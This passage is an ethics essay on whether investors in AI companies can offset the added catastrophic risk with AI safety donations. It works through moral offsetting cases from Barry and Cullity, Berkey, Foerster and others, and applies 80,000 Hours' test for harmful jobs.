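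Brian Berkey sets out Barry and Cullity's cases in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* A man's boat trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected death from cancer downstream. On the same trip, he runs a machine that removes 100 units. Barry and Cullity think this is permissible, because nobody faces more risk than if he had stayed at home. But if the people downstream had already paid him to remove 100 units, he could not also count that removal as offsetting his trip.

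Likewise, a donor who already owes money to AI safety cannot count that money as offsetting an investment. Anthropic's founders also cannot count what they spend on testing their own models properly, since they owe people that testing anyway.

In a third case, the man's neighbour Ned is about to go boating. The man pays Ned to stay at home and goes instead, so the river gets no dirtier than if Ned had gone. Barry and Cullity think the man still acts wrongly, and that people get no credit for stopping someone else from imposing a risk.

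This third case is a problem for AI safety donors. Most of the danger comes from what companies may build in future, so there is little existing danger to clean up. Funding a campaign for a pause is like trying to keep Ned at home, and funding better methods of testing models is like fitting a filter to his boat. Stockpiling masks against an engineered pandemic is closer to cleaning the river. On Barry and Cullity's view, then, most safety grants could not make a wrongful investment permissible, however much they reduced the risk.

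Berkey thinks this is too strict. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units and the man has $100 to spend. He could spend it all on removing 100 units, or he could spend $50 on removing 50 units and pay Ned the other $50 to stay at home. The first plan leaves 1,100 units in the river and the second leaves 1,050, yet Barry and Cullity would permit only the first. Berkey proposes that people who impose a risk should spend at least what it would cost to remove their own pollution, in whatever way protects others most.

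This helps AI donors less than one might expect. Berkey agrees with Barry and Cullity that if no machine can clean the river, paying Ned is no excuse, because the man would be using Ned's bad intentions to justify doing the same thing himself. An investor relies on other people's bad intentions twice when arguing that a venture capitalist would otherwise have funded the company and that the profits will restrain other companies.

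However, these arguments apply only to people whose actions would impose too much risk if they didn't offset it. Someone who buys ten Anthropic shares on the stock exchange adds so little risk that they may not need to offset it.

### Protecting the same people

It also matters whom the offset protects. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity compare Meg, who pollutes and cleans the same river, with Greg, who pollutes one river and cleans another. Greg cannot easily justify himself to the people he has endangered by pointing to the people he has helped.

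John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, argue that carbon offsetters are like Greg. Weather is so chaotic that emitting gas over the Atlantic and absorbing the same amount in the Congo will change where storms strike decades later, killing some people who would have lived and sparing others who would have died. Barry and Cullity reply that this is like shaking the bag before a lottery that decides who will be harmed. Shaking it probably changes who loses, but gives nobody a worse chance. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, accepts that offsets probably move harms around but argues that this need not be unjust.

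AI donors can largely avoid this dispute when the danger is human extinction, because they are then much more like Meg than Greg. An investor who helps an AI company slightly raises everyone's risk of extinction, and a grant that lowers the risk protects the same people. If the investment raises a Malawian farmer's risk by one part in a billion and the grants lower it by ten parts, the farmer has little reason to object to the two together.

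The same is not true of lesser harms. If a company uses the extra capital to build a model that replaces translators, a grant for research on controlling superintelligence does not help the translators. It also does not help someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted fraud.

AI donors also differ from Meg because she runs her machine during the trip, while they make their grants later. Barry and Cullity calculate that carbon offsets that take effect a year late still remove all but a thousandth of the expected harm, because the gases would otherwise stay in the air for more than 1,000 years. A lifetime of emissions would then cause about four hours of lost life instead of six months. AI donors cannot count on having that long. An investor who bought shares in 2021 and makes the first grants in 2027 has left people exposed to the added risk for six years, and the grants will not protect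 anyone if the catastrophe happens before then.

John and colleagues also doubt that leaving everyone's chances unchanged is enough. They imagine Carolina, a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, not knowing who will pick it up. Even if the vest reduces each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it, she has clearly acted wrongly. But Carolina was trying to kill people when she fired, whereas the AI donor never wants anyone to die. The case shows that offsetting cannot excuse attempted murder, which leaves open whether it can excuse adding a small risk as a side effect.

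### When only the profit can pay for the gift

Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting*, considers Jeff, who thinks that eating meat is wrong but would rather give an extra $200 a year to animal charities than give it up. Jeff could give the $200 and also stop eating meat. Foerster argues that a good act offsets a bad one only if the person could have done the good act without the bad one, because otherwise the good act may simply justify the bad one. For example, if a person has to step on someone's foot to rescue five people, the rescue does not offset the stepping, because the stepping was a necessary part of the rescue.

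The reply is stronger for a donor of modest means than for one who was already a billionaire. A donor who could not afford a $2 million grant without AI shares is more like the rescuer than like Jeff. John and colleagues similarly doubt that doing good offsets a harmful act when that act is the only way to fund it, and would call this choosing the lesser evil. A donor with a fortune from elsewhere, as Moskovitz had from Facebook, is more like Jeff because that donor could have made the same grants without owning any AI shares.

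Foerster does not say which moral theory is right, but finds that several give people like Jeff little justification for eating meat, even if they donate. If morality requires the best available set of acts, Jeff should donate and give up meat. If it forbids treating others merely as a means, a donation to one charity cannot change how he treats anyone else. The main exception is a theory that judges Jeff's options by what he would in fact do. If he would keep the $200 whenever he ate no meat, then eating meat and donating may be permissible, though critics think that this excuses people because of their own bad habits.

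John and colleagues add a dilemma about an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety work that saves at least as many lives elsewhere. Nearly everyone thinks he still acted wrongly. But if a donation to help other people can cancel some small wrong, it can presumably cancel a slightly worse one, and so on up to arson. Anyone who accepts small offsets but rejects the arsonist's has to draw a line between two wrongs that are almost equally serious. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because most moral limits are similarly vague, including how fast is too fast when driving past a school.

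Foerster is more hopeful about blame, and argues that a good enough act can make up for the blame a person deserves, even if the bad act remains wrong, provided that the person partly cares about those they help. Someone who donates a kidney mainly to feel better about eating meat, but also to help a stranger, still deserves a lot of credit. By the same reasoning, an investor who wrongly funded an AI company and then spent most of a fortune on making AI safer might deserve no blame overall. In *Moral Indulgences*, Chan and Crummett (2019) use the title phrase for doing wrong and then making up for it with a greater good that goes beyond duty. The term recalls the indulgences that the Catholic Church once granted in return for donations.

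### How much good is enough

If the donor is choosing a lesser evil, the question is how much good it takes to justify the harm. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises people not to take a job that directly does serious harm, even if they expect to do more good overall. It compares this to killing one person and using their organs to save five, which almost everyone thinks is wrong. But most people think enough good can outweigh such a wrong, such as when killing one person is the only way to save 100,000.

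Under its rough test, the person first checks whether the benefits exceed the harms at all. If they are confident that the benefits are 100 times as large, the job is plausibly permissible. People who care mainly about results might accept 10 times, and those who put more weight on rights might demand 1,000. Below 100, the person should check whether they would harm people without consent or as a means to their goal, and whether anyone would suffer exploitation or injustice. If any of these is true, it is probably best not to take the job. When the harm is only a side effect, a benefit two to five times as large may be enough.

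Suppose that each extra dollar for an AI company does as much harm as a dollar spent on safety undoes. The easily replaced investor who gives $2 million then does 40 times as much good as harm, and the investor whom nobody would have replaced does twice as much good as harm. After allowing for broken pledges, other causes and delay, as in the earlier example, these ratios fall to 6 and 0.3, so the second investor fails even the most lenient test.

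The first investor is harder to judge. The harm looks like a side effect, since this donor needs the company to make money and would be just as happy if it did so safely. On that basis, a figure of 6 is enough. But most of the people exposed to the danger have not consented, so under the stricter part of the test the donor should probably not invest unless the figure is near 100.

That seems too demanding here. The person who loses their organs gains nothing when the five are saved, whereas everyone the investment endangers would be safer overall if the donor's estimate is right. This is close to Hansson's condition that a system of risk-taking should benefit each person exposed to it.

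The donor's estimate may be wrong, though. 80,000 Hours warns that people who think they have found an unusually large benefit are probably too optimistic, and urges special caution if they stand to gain money or status. If a donor compares 20 investments and picks the one that seems to do the most good for the least harm, it is likely to be the one whose benefits the donor has overestimated most. A donor who keeps half the profit, $2 million, also has a financial incentive not to check the estimate.

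### What a consequentialist would do

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, have no objection in principle to doing harm for a greater good. But they cannot defend an investment just by showing that the good it does offsets the harm, because most consequentialists think that people should choose the best option available, and a donor usually has better options than that investment. Giving away all the extra profit does twice as much good as giving away half. Buying listed shares usually adds less to the company's capital than investing in a funding round. And if a company outside AI offered the same return, the donor could make the same grants without funding AI at all.

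The donor in the first example, who invests $1 million and later gives away $2 million, could instead donate the original $1 million now. By the guesses in the 2026 forecast, this would reduce the risk more, because $1 million for safety nonprofits today does nearly twice as much good as $2 million spent on computing power later. Giving away the whole $6 million later would do more good than either, as long as the money arrived in time.

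80,000 Hours thinks that even consequentialists should normally avoid seriously harmful jobs, because such jobs have harms that are easy to overlook. They can damage a whole movement's reputation, make similar choices more acceptable to people who will donate nothing, and gradually change a person's character. Well-known AI safety donors who own AI shares risk all three. The break-even formula does not include the harm done if a legislator dismisses a warning about AI because its funder owns $50 million of Anthropic stock.

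Some holders will keep their shares regardless of the argument. Foerster suggests that people who know they will not do everything they should can start with whatever does the most good for the least effort, and calls this *moral triaging*. A holder who cannot bear to sell might start by making a binding gift of the profits this year. The gift would be worth making even if keeping the shares were still wrong.
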